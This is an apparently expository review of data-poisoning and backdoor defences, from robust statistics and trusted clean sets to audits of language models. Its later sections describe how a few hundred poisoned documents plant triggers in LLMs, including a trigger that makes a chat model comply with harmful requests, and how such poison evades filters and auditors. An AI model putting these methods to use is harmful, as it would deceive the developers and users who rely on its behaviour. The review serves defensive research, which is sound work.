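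Those first attacks used visible triggers and wrong labels, and the method did much worse against subtler ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes that each contained 100 poisoned images. The filter was given the poisoned class and could discard about 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it removed none of the poisoned ones. In its best case it removed about half. The paper attributes this to the poisoned images having nearly the same features as clean images of the class. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) also found no clear separation between the scores of 5,000 clean and 500 backdoored examples per dataset.

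The original method can fail when a class varies most in a direction unrelated to the poison, such as the background of its photographs. In 2021 Hayase, Kong and colleagues proposed SPECTRE, which first makes a robust estimate of how the clean features vary. After correcting for that variation, the filter can detect a smaller trace of poison.

SPECTRE helped, but not consistently. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against backdoors in very small synthetic training sets, which developers make by condensing larger ones. SPECTRE detected the poison well in some cases, including one with photographs of house numbers, but couldn't separate it from clean data on CIFAR-10. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that it generally identified poisoned images well, but not when there were many of them, so the researchers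 ran another filter first and used SPECTRE on what was left.

The guarantees for the spectral filter concern only the mean, so these failures don't contradict them. A backdoor can work without moving the mean of the features much. The features also come from a network that has already trained on the poisoned data, so the clean examples may not be stable in the sense the proofs require.

### When honest data are varied

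Each of these guarantees depends on honest data being fairly uniform, and real data often aren't. Suppose the 5 percent of points lying 100 units out in the first example are genuine records from a small group of patients. The numbers are the same as before, so a filter that expects a variance of 1 will remove them all, and its estimate of the overall mean will be wrong by 5 units.

One could instead use the bounded-variance guarantee with the real variance of 476, which makes σ about 22. The guaranteed error is then of order 22 × √0.05, or about 5 units. So the filter can tolerate the minority, but an adversary who controls 5 percent of the data could do as much damage as in the original attack.

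Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it, but it also removed data from some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four data points, and the researchers consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. Removing them would be a serious fault in a medical model meant to serve Turkish patients too, though it may be acceptable for drawing a map.

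In distributed training, Krum's guarantee depends on honest updates coming from the same distribution, which they don't when participants' data differ. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, sends unusual updates, which Krum will rarely choose. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested several rules with four participants whose data differed. A backdoor succeeded 94.9 percent of the time with plain averaging, 49.8 percent with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4 percent with Krum. Against attacks on general accuracy, however, Krum's results varied widely between runs. Krum's guarantee didn't apply to this test in any case, because it doesn't cover even one hostile participant among four.

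Heavy tails, where extreme values are common, cause a similar problem. A filter with cut-offs designed for a bell curve will remove genuine extreme values as if they were corrupted. The random filter avoids this as long as the variance has a known, finite limit, but it has the larger error of order σ√ε. If the variance has no limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Diakonikolas and Kane also show that if nothing is assumed about the clean data, an adversary can erase all information about the mean by corrupting a small share of the points.

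A standard spectral filter therefore needs a value for the normal variance before it starts. Lee and colleagues point out that, in practice, users estimate this value from other data they believe to be clean, and they may not have any.

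## Where does the trusted clean data come from?

Many defences against poisoning start from a trusted set, a small set of data that the defender assumes is clean and compares everything else with. (Researchers also call it a base set.) It supplies the outside information that a filter lacks when it has only the suspect data to learn from. Defenders use it in several ways:

- To calibrate a detector. A method called MNTD uses the trusted set to train 256 clean models and 256 deliberately poisoned ones, then learns to tell the two kinds apart.
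- To reweight the training data. MW-Net gives each training example a weight, and adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the trusted set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) considers this approach effective when little clean data is available.
- To remove a backdoor from a finished model. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model put any trusted image into one particular class. It then adds the pattern to some of the trusted images and trains the model to classify them correctly anyway. I-BAU works in a similar way, while other methods use the trusted set to decide which parts of the network to delete.

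Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list how much clean data such defences assume. The five tested below need 100 or 1,000 examples each. De-Pois needs a fifth of the training data by default, which is 10,000 verified images for CIFAR-10.

### When poison gets into the trusted set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens if some of the trusted examples are poisoned. The last column gives the result of random guessing for the two detectors and of using no defence for the others.

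| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison in the set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | Detection score (AUC) | 99.92 | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78 | 50 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
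| MW-Net | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The frequency detector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's fine detail. A single image made it far worse than guessing, probably because the detector learned from that image that the trigger was normal.

I-BAU was more sensitive than Neural Cleanse to poisoned images in the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to I-BAU adding its pattern to fewer trusted images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh the retraining.

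They summarise these results by saying that defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1 percent poison in the trusted set, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five defences. But only I-BAU's trusted set had less than 1 percent poison. In MW-Net's trusted set, 20 percent of the labels were wrong, the same share as in the training data it was supposed to correct, and MW-Net still raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over no defence.

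A random sample of the training data isn't reliably clean enough for the more fragile defences. If 1 percent of the data is poisoned, a sample of 100 has only a 37 percent chance of being entirely clean. For a 95 percent chance, the poisoned share would have to be below about 0.05 percent for a sample of 100, and below about 0.005 percent for a sample of 1,000.

### Choosing clean examples by machine or by eye

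A defender with only untrusted data could try to pick out the examples most likely to be clean. This should be easier than finding every poisoned example, because a few hundred good examples are enough and the defender can reject anything doubtful.

Zeng and colleagues tried five automated outlier scores on CIFAR-10, including distance from the class centre, a spectral score and training loss. They kept the 100 least suspicious images in each class. The table shows how many of the 100 images kept for the attacked class were clean.

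| Attack | Random choice | Best of the five methods | Worst of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | 83 | 93 | 69 |
| Backdoor with a visible patch and wrong labels | 67 | 76 | 62 |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| One chosen error, with correct labels | 90 | 92 | 73 |

None of the five methods beat random choice on all four attacks. The method that scored zero compared each image with a typical member of its class, which it reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. That model had learned to treat the trigger as a sign of the class, so the poisoned images probably looked the most typical, an effect much like masking.

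People did better, but only on some kinds of poison. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 images, each with 10 percent poison from a different attack. Three inspectors checked each set, and no inspector saw more than one. They also rejected 9 percent of the clean images on average. Using that figure throughout, one can calculate how much poison would remain among the images they approved:

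| What the attacker changed | Poison the inspectors missed | Poison among approved images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | 1.0% |
| Labels and images | 11% | 1.3% |
| Images only | 86% | 9.5% |

Inspection was close to useless against attacks that leave the labels correct. Rejecting a tenth of the images at random would miss 90 percent of the poison. Even for the other attacks, a trusted set of 100 approved images would contain about one poisoned image on average, which was enough to disable the frequency detector. But the images were only 32 pixels wide, and inspectors might do better with larger ones.

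### Meta-Sift's split

Zeng and colleagues propose an automated method of their own, Meta-Sift. It looks for a way to divide the data into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If *B* is the part used for training, the method looks for the *B* that maximises

the total loss, on the examples outside *B*, of the model trained on *B*

*B* must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from each class.

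Suppose a tenth of the images labelled "dog" are really cats. A model trained without those cats will classify them as cats, so its loss on them is high. If the split leaves out some real dogs instead, the model will still classify most of them correctly, so its loss is low. The split with the highest loss should therefore leave out the mislabelled cats.

Checking every possible split is impossible, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

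1. Train a network on all the data for one pass.
2. Make a second pass in which a small additional network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. The main network learns mostly from examples with high weights, while the small one tries to give low weights to examples that the main network fits badly.
3. Repeat this to obtain five such pairs of networks.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, have each pair weigh its own version, and average the five weights.
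5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift took about eight minutes and selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of twelve attacks, even when 40 percent of the attacked data was poisoned. On a dataset of traffic signs, I-BAU reduced one backdoor's success rate from 97 to 11 percent with images that Meta-Sift had selected, and to 13 percent with images known to be clean. With images selected at random from the poisoned data, the success rate was still 97 percent.

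The method can reliably select only about 5 percent of a dataset, which is enough for a trusted set but too little to train a good model. It also makes two assumptions about the poisoned data.

One assumption is that poisoned examples are a minority in every class. When Zeng and colleagues raised the poisoned share to one half, the selected data contained 24 to 63 percent as much poison as a random selection. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable for any majority rule, since a model trained on the poisoned half may do as badly on the clean half as a model trained on the clean half does on the poisoned half.

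The other assumption is that a model trained on clean data will fit poisoned data badly. This is plausible when the labels are wrong. Zeng and colleagues argue that it holds for every attack, because any manipulation shifts the data away from the clean distribution. But such a shift doesn't necessarily produce a high loss. If someone slightly alters a photograph of a dog and leaves the label alone, a model trained on clean data may still classify it as a dog. Meta-Sift kept such images out of its small selections, but on the traffic-sign data it admitted them sooner than mislabelled images as the selection grew.

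Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift against attackers who knew the method and had all the data. In one test, they altered the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data fitted them almost perfectly. In another, they altered the poisoned images until the five existing pairs of networks selected only poisoned images for the attacked class. When they reran Meta-Sift on the altered data, the 1,000 images it selected were clean in both tests.

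These tests are only partly reassuring, because the alterations also ruined some of the attacks. The backdoor with correct labels had succeeded every time, but after the alterations it succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The test of the backdoor with wrong labels is better evidence, because that attack still succeeded about 90 percent of the time and Meta-Sift still kept it out. But in both tests the attacker worked against networks that were already trained and didn't anticipate how new ones would respond to the altered images. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack could anticipate this.

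### A test in transfer learning

Meta-Sift did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) studies developers who download a trained network and train only its last few layers on their own data. In one case, traffic-sign images with a backdoor pattern blended into them made up a quarter of the attacked class. Meta-Sift chose 30 images from that class as clean, but 16 of them were poisoned, compared with the seven or eight that random choice would have picked.

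*Secure Transfer Learning* proposes a replacement that keeps an example only if it belongs to the largest group in its class at every network layer the method examines. Among those examples, the method prefers ones whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. Its selections were entirely clean in 212 of 225 tests, with poison making up 10 to 30 percent of the attacked class.

Both methods are consensus filters that assume most of the data is honest. A trusted set chosen this way can improve other defences, but it can't be used to independently check whether most of the data is honest, because choosing it relied on that assumption.

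A defence can fail even with a clean trusted set. *Secure Transfer Learning* tested a method called Confusion Training with 1,000 clean examples. The method trains a model on the suspect data alongside deliberately mislabelled clean examples, so that the model forgets ordinary patterns and keeps only the backdoor. It then flags any suspect example that the model still fits. When only the model's last few layers were trained, the method caught none of the poison from two simple backdoors.

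### When honest data are the minority

All the methods so far for choosing a trusted set need an honest majority. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what is possible when only a fraction α of the data is honest and the rest may be anything.

With α = 0.3, 300 of 1,000 temperature readings are honest and cluster around 20 degrees. The adversary controls the other 700 and uses 300 of them to imitate the honest cluster at 30 degrees and another 300 to imitate it at 40. Nothing in the data shows which of the three clusters is honest, so a rule that gives one answer will be wrong in at least two of the three possible cases.

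A rule that is allowed to give several answers can do better by returning 20, 30 and 40. The adversary can't force a fourth answer with another separate copy, because that would take 300 readings and only 100 are left. In general, the data can contain at most 1/α (here 3.3) separate clusters of the honest size.

In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The methods that Charikar and colleagues study need a list of about 1/α candidates, or some fixed power of that, depending on the problem.

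The guarantee holds because false data that resemble the genuine data can bias the answer only a little, and the learner can separate false data that differ a lot into their own cluster. For the mean of data with standard deviation σ in every direction, the best candidate's error is of order σ/√α, or about 1.8σ when α is 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The learner can then use a few trusted points to choose from the list, which Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. In the example, one verified reading of 20.4 degrees would be enough. When the candidates are harder to tell apart, more verified points are needed, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose a verified point has a one in ten chance of being compatible with any given false candidate. With three candidates, two verified points leave at most a 2 percent chance that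 a false one survives. With 1,000 candidates, five points reduce that chance to about 1 percent.

The trusted points can be far too few to learn from directly. With 10,000 coordinates, the average of five points is typically about 45 standard deviations from the true mean. If those five points are used only to choose from a good list of candidate means, the error can be close to that of the best candidate, about two standard deviations, ignoring constant factors. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that choosing well can't make up for an inaccurate list, and that earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists. It also reports that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

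The same idea applies to people who label data. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a crowd in which most workers may be hostile, so that majority voting makes the labels worse. Suppose 30 percent of workers are honest and each of those errs at most 1 percent of the time. A wrong answer can then attract at most about 70.3 percent of the crowd, so any larger majority must be right. If the majority is smaller, a trusted expert answers the question, and the learner drops the workers who got it wrong. Hostile workers must therefore answer correctly or risk being dropped. For a fixed honest share, the number of questions for the expert doesn't grow with the amount of data. The proof requires honest workers' error rate to be less than one-sixteenth of the honest share, or about 1.9 percent here.

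All of this assumes that the trusted points are honest. If the only verified reading is one of the adversary's 30-degree readings, the adversary determines the answer.

### Records, audits and own collection

Charikar and colleagues note that the same money can often buy either a small, accurate dataset or a large, less reliable one. Their results suggest buying some of each, since a few verified points can make a large untrusted dataset usable. There are several ways to get those points.

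Provenance records show who supplied an item, when, and what has happened to it since. They don't show that the item is clean. They are easiest to keep from the start and may be impossible to reconstruct later. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of one such dataset by buying expired domains on the list. For a list of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images whose origins would appear unchanged. If the collector had also stored a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, anyone could detect the substitution. But a hash can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the collector first saved it.

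Records of who supplied each item are still useful after an attack, because a developer who finds one bad item can use them to examine or remove everything else from the same supplier.

Random audits check the content itself. If an inspector who never makes mistakes examines 1,000 random items and finds no poison, we can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.3 percent of the data is poisoned. If the inspector misses 86 percent of the poison, as people did with correctly labelled images, the same result only shows that the share is below about 2.1 percent. In Koh and colleagues' spam experiment, 1 percent was enough to do serious harm. A useful audit therefore needs slow, expert examination of each item, and Han and colleagues stress that its cost grows in proportion to the number of items.

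Most defences keep only the examples that pass an audit, but SAGE also uses the ones that fail. It compares each remaining image with every verified example, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and discards the image if at least half of the total weight falls on verified poison. The similarity measure comes from a network trained on a separate dataset, so the poison can't influence it.

Han and colleagues gave SAGE 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: 20 clean ones, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. Against three attacks that each aimed to cause one chosen error, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and discarded less than 2 percent of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, reducing the success rate of one from 91 to 13 percent but that of another only from 94 to 46 percent.

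The figure of 22 understates the work involved, because the experiment supplied the two poisoned images, so nobody had to find them. Poison made up 1 percent of the training data, so an inspector who made no mistakes would need to check about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. An inspector who missed 86 percent of poisoned images would need to check about 1,400, and at the error rate in Zeng and colleagues' study would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when poisoned images are mistakenly verified as clean, or when an attacker makes the poisoned images less similar to one another. They consider the second the more fundamental threat, since SAGE relies on that similarity.

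Collecting the data oneself prevents strangers from contributing to it, but it isn't always possible. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where a clean set would require someone to monitor both the filming and the uploading. It also says that companies may be reluctant to collect or provide clean data for their own applications. Some defences therefore do without a trusted set. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) separates poisoned from clean images by how they respond to small, chosen changes. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it reduced the average attack success from 74 to 0.3 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. But it relies on poisoned images responding differently from clean ones, and *Secure Transfer Learning* found that several other assumptions about how poisoned data behaves failed when the training method changed.

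A trusted set that the developer collects must also resemble the honest part of the untrusted data. Photographs taken in one company's offices may be clean but look little like honest photographs on the web. Coverage mattered even in Han and colleagues' small verified sets. SAGE discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when they drew the clean examples at random, compared with a few hundred when they took two from each class.

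## Does poisoned data have to look unusual?

Even with a trusted set of clean examples, a filter can only catch poison that differs from clean data in a way the filter can measure. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor need not create any such difference.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs labelled "cat", and 50 of the cats wear hats. Their owners may have dressed them up, or an attacker may have edited in the hats so that the trained model will call anything wearing a hat a cat. If the editing is good enough, the dataset is the same in both cases, and every label is correct. A filter that uses only the data must treat the photographs the same way in both cases, so it will either discard genuine ones in the first case or keep poisoned ones in the second.

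This is the same kind of swap that limits the median to a breakdown point of one half, but here the suspicious group makes up only 5 percent of the class. A clean majority doesn't help because the other 950 photographs can't be used to tell whether clean cat photographs sometimes include hats. The guarantees for spectral filters avoid this problem by assuming something about the clean data, such as a limit on their variance. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

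The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. In a second demonstration, they used an ordinary model trained on unaltered ImageNet data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture was enough to make the model classify it as "tennis ball", so unaltered data had produced something that works just like a backdoor.

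These demonstrations are not a formal proof, and a person might have spotted the pasted hats. A defender who wants a model that hats can't fool may also not care where the hats came from, since reducing the model's reliance on them would help either way. But that is a different task from finding the poisoned examples, and it requires the defender to decide which features the model should ignore.

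### What each defence assumes

If no filter can work without assumptions, every filter that does work must be making some. Khaddaj and colleagues identify them for four families of defence:

| Defence | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for outliers in a network's learned features, as SPECTRE does | Poisoned and clean examples separate there | Attacks designed to prevent the separation |
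| Looks for a trigger of a certain size or shape | The attacker's trigger fits the description | Other triggers that are still hard to notice, such as the hat |
| Looks for examples that don't help the model on clean data | Poison is incompatible with clean data | Some attacks that leave the labels correct |
| Guarantees that a small number of poisoned examples can't change the result | Features that occur in many honest examples are enough for good accuracy | Data in which many useful features are rare |

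The last family of defenses, covered in the next section, doesn't try to detect poison. It can protect against only a few poisoned examples without losing much accuracy.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own: the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. To measure its strength, let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly *k* of the training examples have it. The strength at *k* is the effect of one more:

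*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This assumption is attractive because it is linked to the attack's success. Suppose 750 poisoned images raise a trigger's success rate from 0 to 90 percent. Each image adds 0.12 percentage points on average, so at least one must add that much or more. A trigger with no strength at any *k* would not raise the success rate at all.

Measuring strength requires training many models. For each experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used them to estimate how much every training image affects the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, and usually discarded the 10% of the data that appeared most often in these groups.

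This table covers four of the eight attacks tested and shows accuracy on images that contain the trigger. "Incompatibility" is a defence from the third family.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 10.7% | 13.3% | not reported | 85.2% | 83.7% |
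| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler method, 10% poison | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new defence was the only one that worked well against all eight attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two to three percentage points. The incompatibility defence did slightly better against six of the attacks but much worse against the one in the last row.

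The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5 percent of the data was poisoned. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger so thoroughly that one more image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore essentially zero. The estimated strengths ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Khaddaj and colleagues used random subsets of 30 percent instead, the figure rose to 99 percent.

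A successful backdoor must be strong at some subset size *k*, but the defender has to measure near that size to detect it. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes, training thousands of networks for each.

A more basic difficulty is that legitimate features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. If such a group has a stronger effect than the backdoor, the method may remove the dog photographs and leave the poisoned data in. They reply that the stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead. That is fair as a definition, but an attacker may be satisfied with a weaker trigger, and a developer may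 want to keep the dog photographs. The eight attacks also came from earlier work, so nobody had designed them to defeat this defence.

### Room to memorise a backdoor

Whether a backdoor is possible depends on both the model and the data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a learner that chooses between two labels, using the rule that makes the fewest errors on its training data. The attacker adds examples that carry a trigger and a false label. The trigger must not change an example's correct label, and the attacker wants the learner to still do well on ordinary data.

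Suppose a spam filter scores each message by adding up the weights of the words in it, and ten of the 5,000 words it uses never appear in honest mail. The honest data doesn't determine those ten weights, because changing them has no effect on how the filter scores honest mail. If poisoned messages link one of the ten words to the label "legitimate", the filter can learn that link and still classify all honest mail correctly.

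Manoj and Blum call this spare room memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all irrelevant to honest data, that the model could label in any combination while still classifying honest data perfectly. They prove that the kind of backdoor they study is possible exactly when this capacity, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce, is at least one. In the example the capacity is at least ten, which allows ten backdoors at once.

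If honest data fill every part of the space of possible inputs, a linear classifier has zero capacity, because it can't shift its boundary without misclassifying some of those data. Large neural networks are unlikely to have zero capacity, since they can memorise a great deal. Limiting how much they memorise would probably reduce their accuracy. Manoj and Blum cite evidence that good performance depends on memorising rare but genuine examples.

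Their analysis also shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how rich the family of rules is and how reliable the backdoor must be, not on the number of clean examples. Enough poisoned examples can therefore plant the backdoor even if they are a vanishingly small share of the data.

### Checking one half against the other

Manoj and Blum also consider training a resistant model directly instead of filtering the data. They show that, under certain conditions, solving either problem solves the other.

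Their measure is robust loss, which counts an example as an error if any permitted trigger would make the model misclassify it. A defender with a good filter can remove most of the poison and then minimise robust loss on the remaining data. A defender with a good training method can turn it into a filter:

1. Minimise robust loss on all the data. If the result is low, keep everything, because the model is already resistant.
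2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves.
3. Use the resistant training method on each half.
4. Let each model label the other half, and discard every example where the model disagrees with the given label.

This approach resembles Brodley and Friedl's cross-checking, in which every classifier can learn a planted rule. Here the two halves expose the poison only because the training method can already resist it.

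Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the resistant models have a robust error of at most 1 percent. The proof then implies that, with high probability, at most 60 poisoned examples remain and at most 200 honest ones are lost.

The equivalence has several conditions:

- The learner knows every trigger the attacker might use, and none of them changes the correct label.
- There is enough clean data for the family of rules in use.
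- Poison makes up at most a third of the data when going from a filter to a resistant model, and at most a sixth in the other direction. In that direction the training method must also tolerate twice the actual share.
- A practical version needs a fast way to minimise robust loss. One exists for linear classifiers with certain simple sets of triggers, but not for every problem.

The first condition is a strong assumption about the attack, so these results fit Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that some such assumption is unavoidable. The condition may be reasonable for small changes to an image's pixels, but it is much harder to meet for text, where almost any phrase could be a trigger and many phrases change the right answer.

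### 250 documents

Manoj and Blum's point about quantity matters most for language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could realistically control, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested backdoor poisoning by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models saw proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger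 phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

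Larger models were also trained on more text, so two effects could have cancelled out. The extra clean text might weaken the poison, while larger models might learn more from each example. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack was about equally effective with each amount, so a fourfold difference in clean data mattered little at those sizes.

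They found the same pattern in two other settings:

- They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through, with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.
- They fine-tuned a finished chat model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, so that it would comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

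These results are good evidence about simple backdoors, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. More complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples, and today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments also didn't include a filter, which might well have flagged documents full of random tokens.

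### Why a fixed number defeats a percentage

Most of the defences covered so far describe the attacker by the share ε of the data it corrupts. When ε is 0.00016 percent, the guarantees for robust averages are easy to satisfy because so little data can hardly move a mean, but the backdoor still works.

Random audits also become impractical. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents. An inspector who never makes mistakes would need to read about three million of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

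A filter has better prospects because it can wrongly discard some clean documents and still work. Discarding the most suspicious 1 percent would remove 2.6 million documents, which a developer might accept, but nearly all the poison has to be among them. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents, a filter that catches three quarters leaves 250, which was enough in these experiments. It would have to catch 90 percent to bring the number down to 100. Collecting more clean text doesn't solve the problem either, and a larger collection may give the attacker more places to put the poison.

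### When the share still matters

The rule doesn't hold for every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison meant to give a model a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion. In their tests, doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when their share of the data stayed the same: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

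*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a related result for text that promotes one option over another. These are the increases in how often a model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted option:

| Poisoned share of tokens | After initial training | After fine-tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
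| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

When the dataset stays the same size, a larger poisoned share also means more poisoned text, so these figures don't separate the effect of share from the effect of count. They show a gradual effect with no obvious threshold. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent.

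*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also varies the poisoned share of tokens and finds that its effect on general performance depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

The difference probably arises because more honest text adds evidence about two well-known options, but none against a trigger phrase that never appears in it.

Even for triggers, the number of poisoned examples isn't always enough to predict whether poisoning works. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer "Michael" in German but not other prompts. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches of 128 contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the success rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent at every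 amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

Clean data could also help the attack. Another model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour without clean data, but with 97,500 clean examples it reached 92 percent from 2,500 poisoned ones. The clean examples presumably taught it when not to answer in German. The 92 percent figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that mixing in clean data can make a backdoor more precise before weakening it.

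### Filters on fine-tuning text

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check thoroughly, so filters ought to do better there. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested several filters on a mathematics question-and-answer dataset with 5,040 honest examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed, not to plant a backdoor.

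They tried three detectors of unusual text, applying each to the questions, the answers and both together. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 2 percent of examples, which matched the true share of poison. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, caught 39 percent of the poisoned examples, and 37 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.378 out of 1, compared with about 0.02 for random flagging.

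CVDD therefore did much better than chance but still left about 60 poisoned examples. In a separate test with only 50 poisoned examples, one model leaked 3.7 times as many questions almost word for word as it did without poisoning, so the filter would probably not have stopped the attack.

Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge each example for quality, safety and privacy. It scored 0.024, no better than chance. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with no harmful content, so there was little for the model to flag. This is one test on one dataset, and none of the filters used information about the kind of poison.

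Knowing about the poison may not be enough to filter it out. Draganov and colleagues found that their poison survived even filters given a full description of it. The same filters removed several other kinds of poison almost completely, so they are still useful against less subtle attacks.

### Auditing the model and tracing the data

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage: they can examine both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison. Even if the poison looks ordinary, a successful attack must change what the model does.

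Draganov and colleagues tested several such audits. In the simplest, they asked the model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used a second model to judge whether something seemed wrong. This audit raised an alarm in every test of a model with a planted attitude, but also in 30 percent of the tests of a clean model, so an alarm alone is weak evidence. An automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

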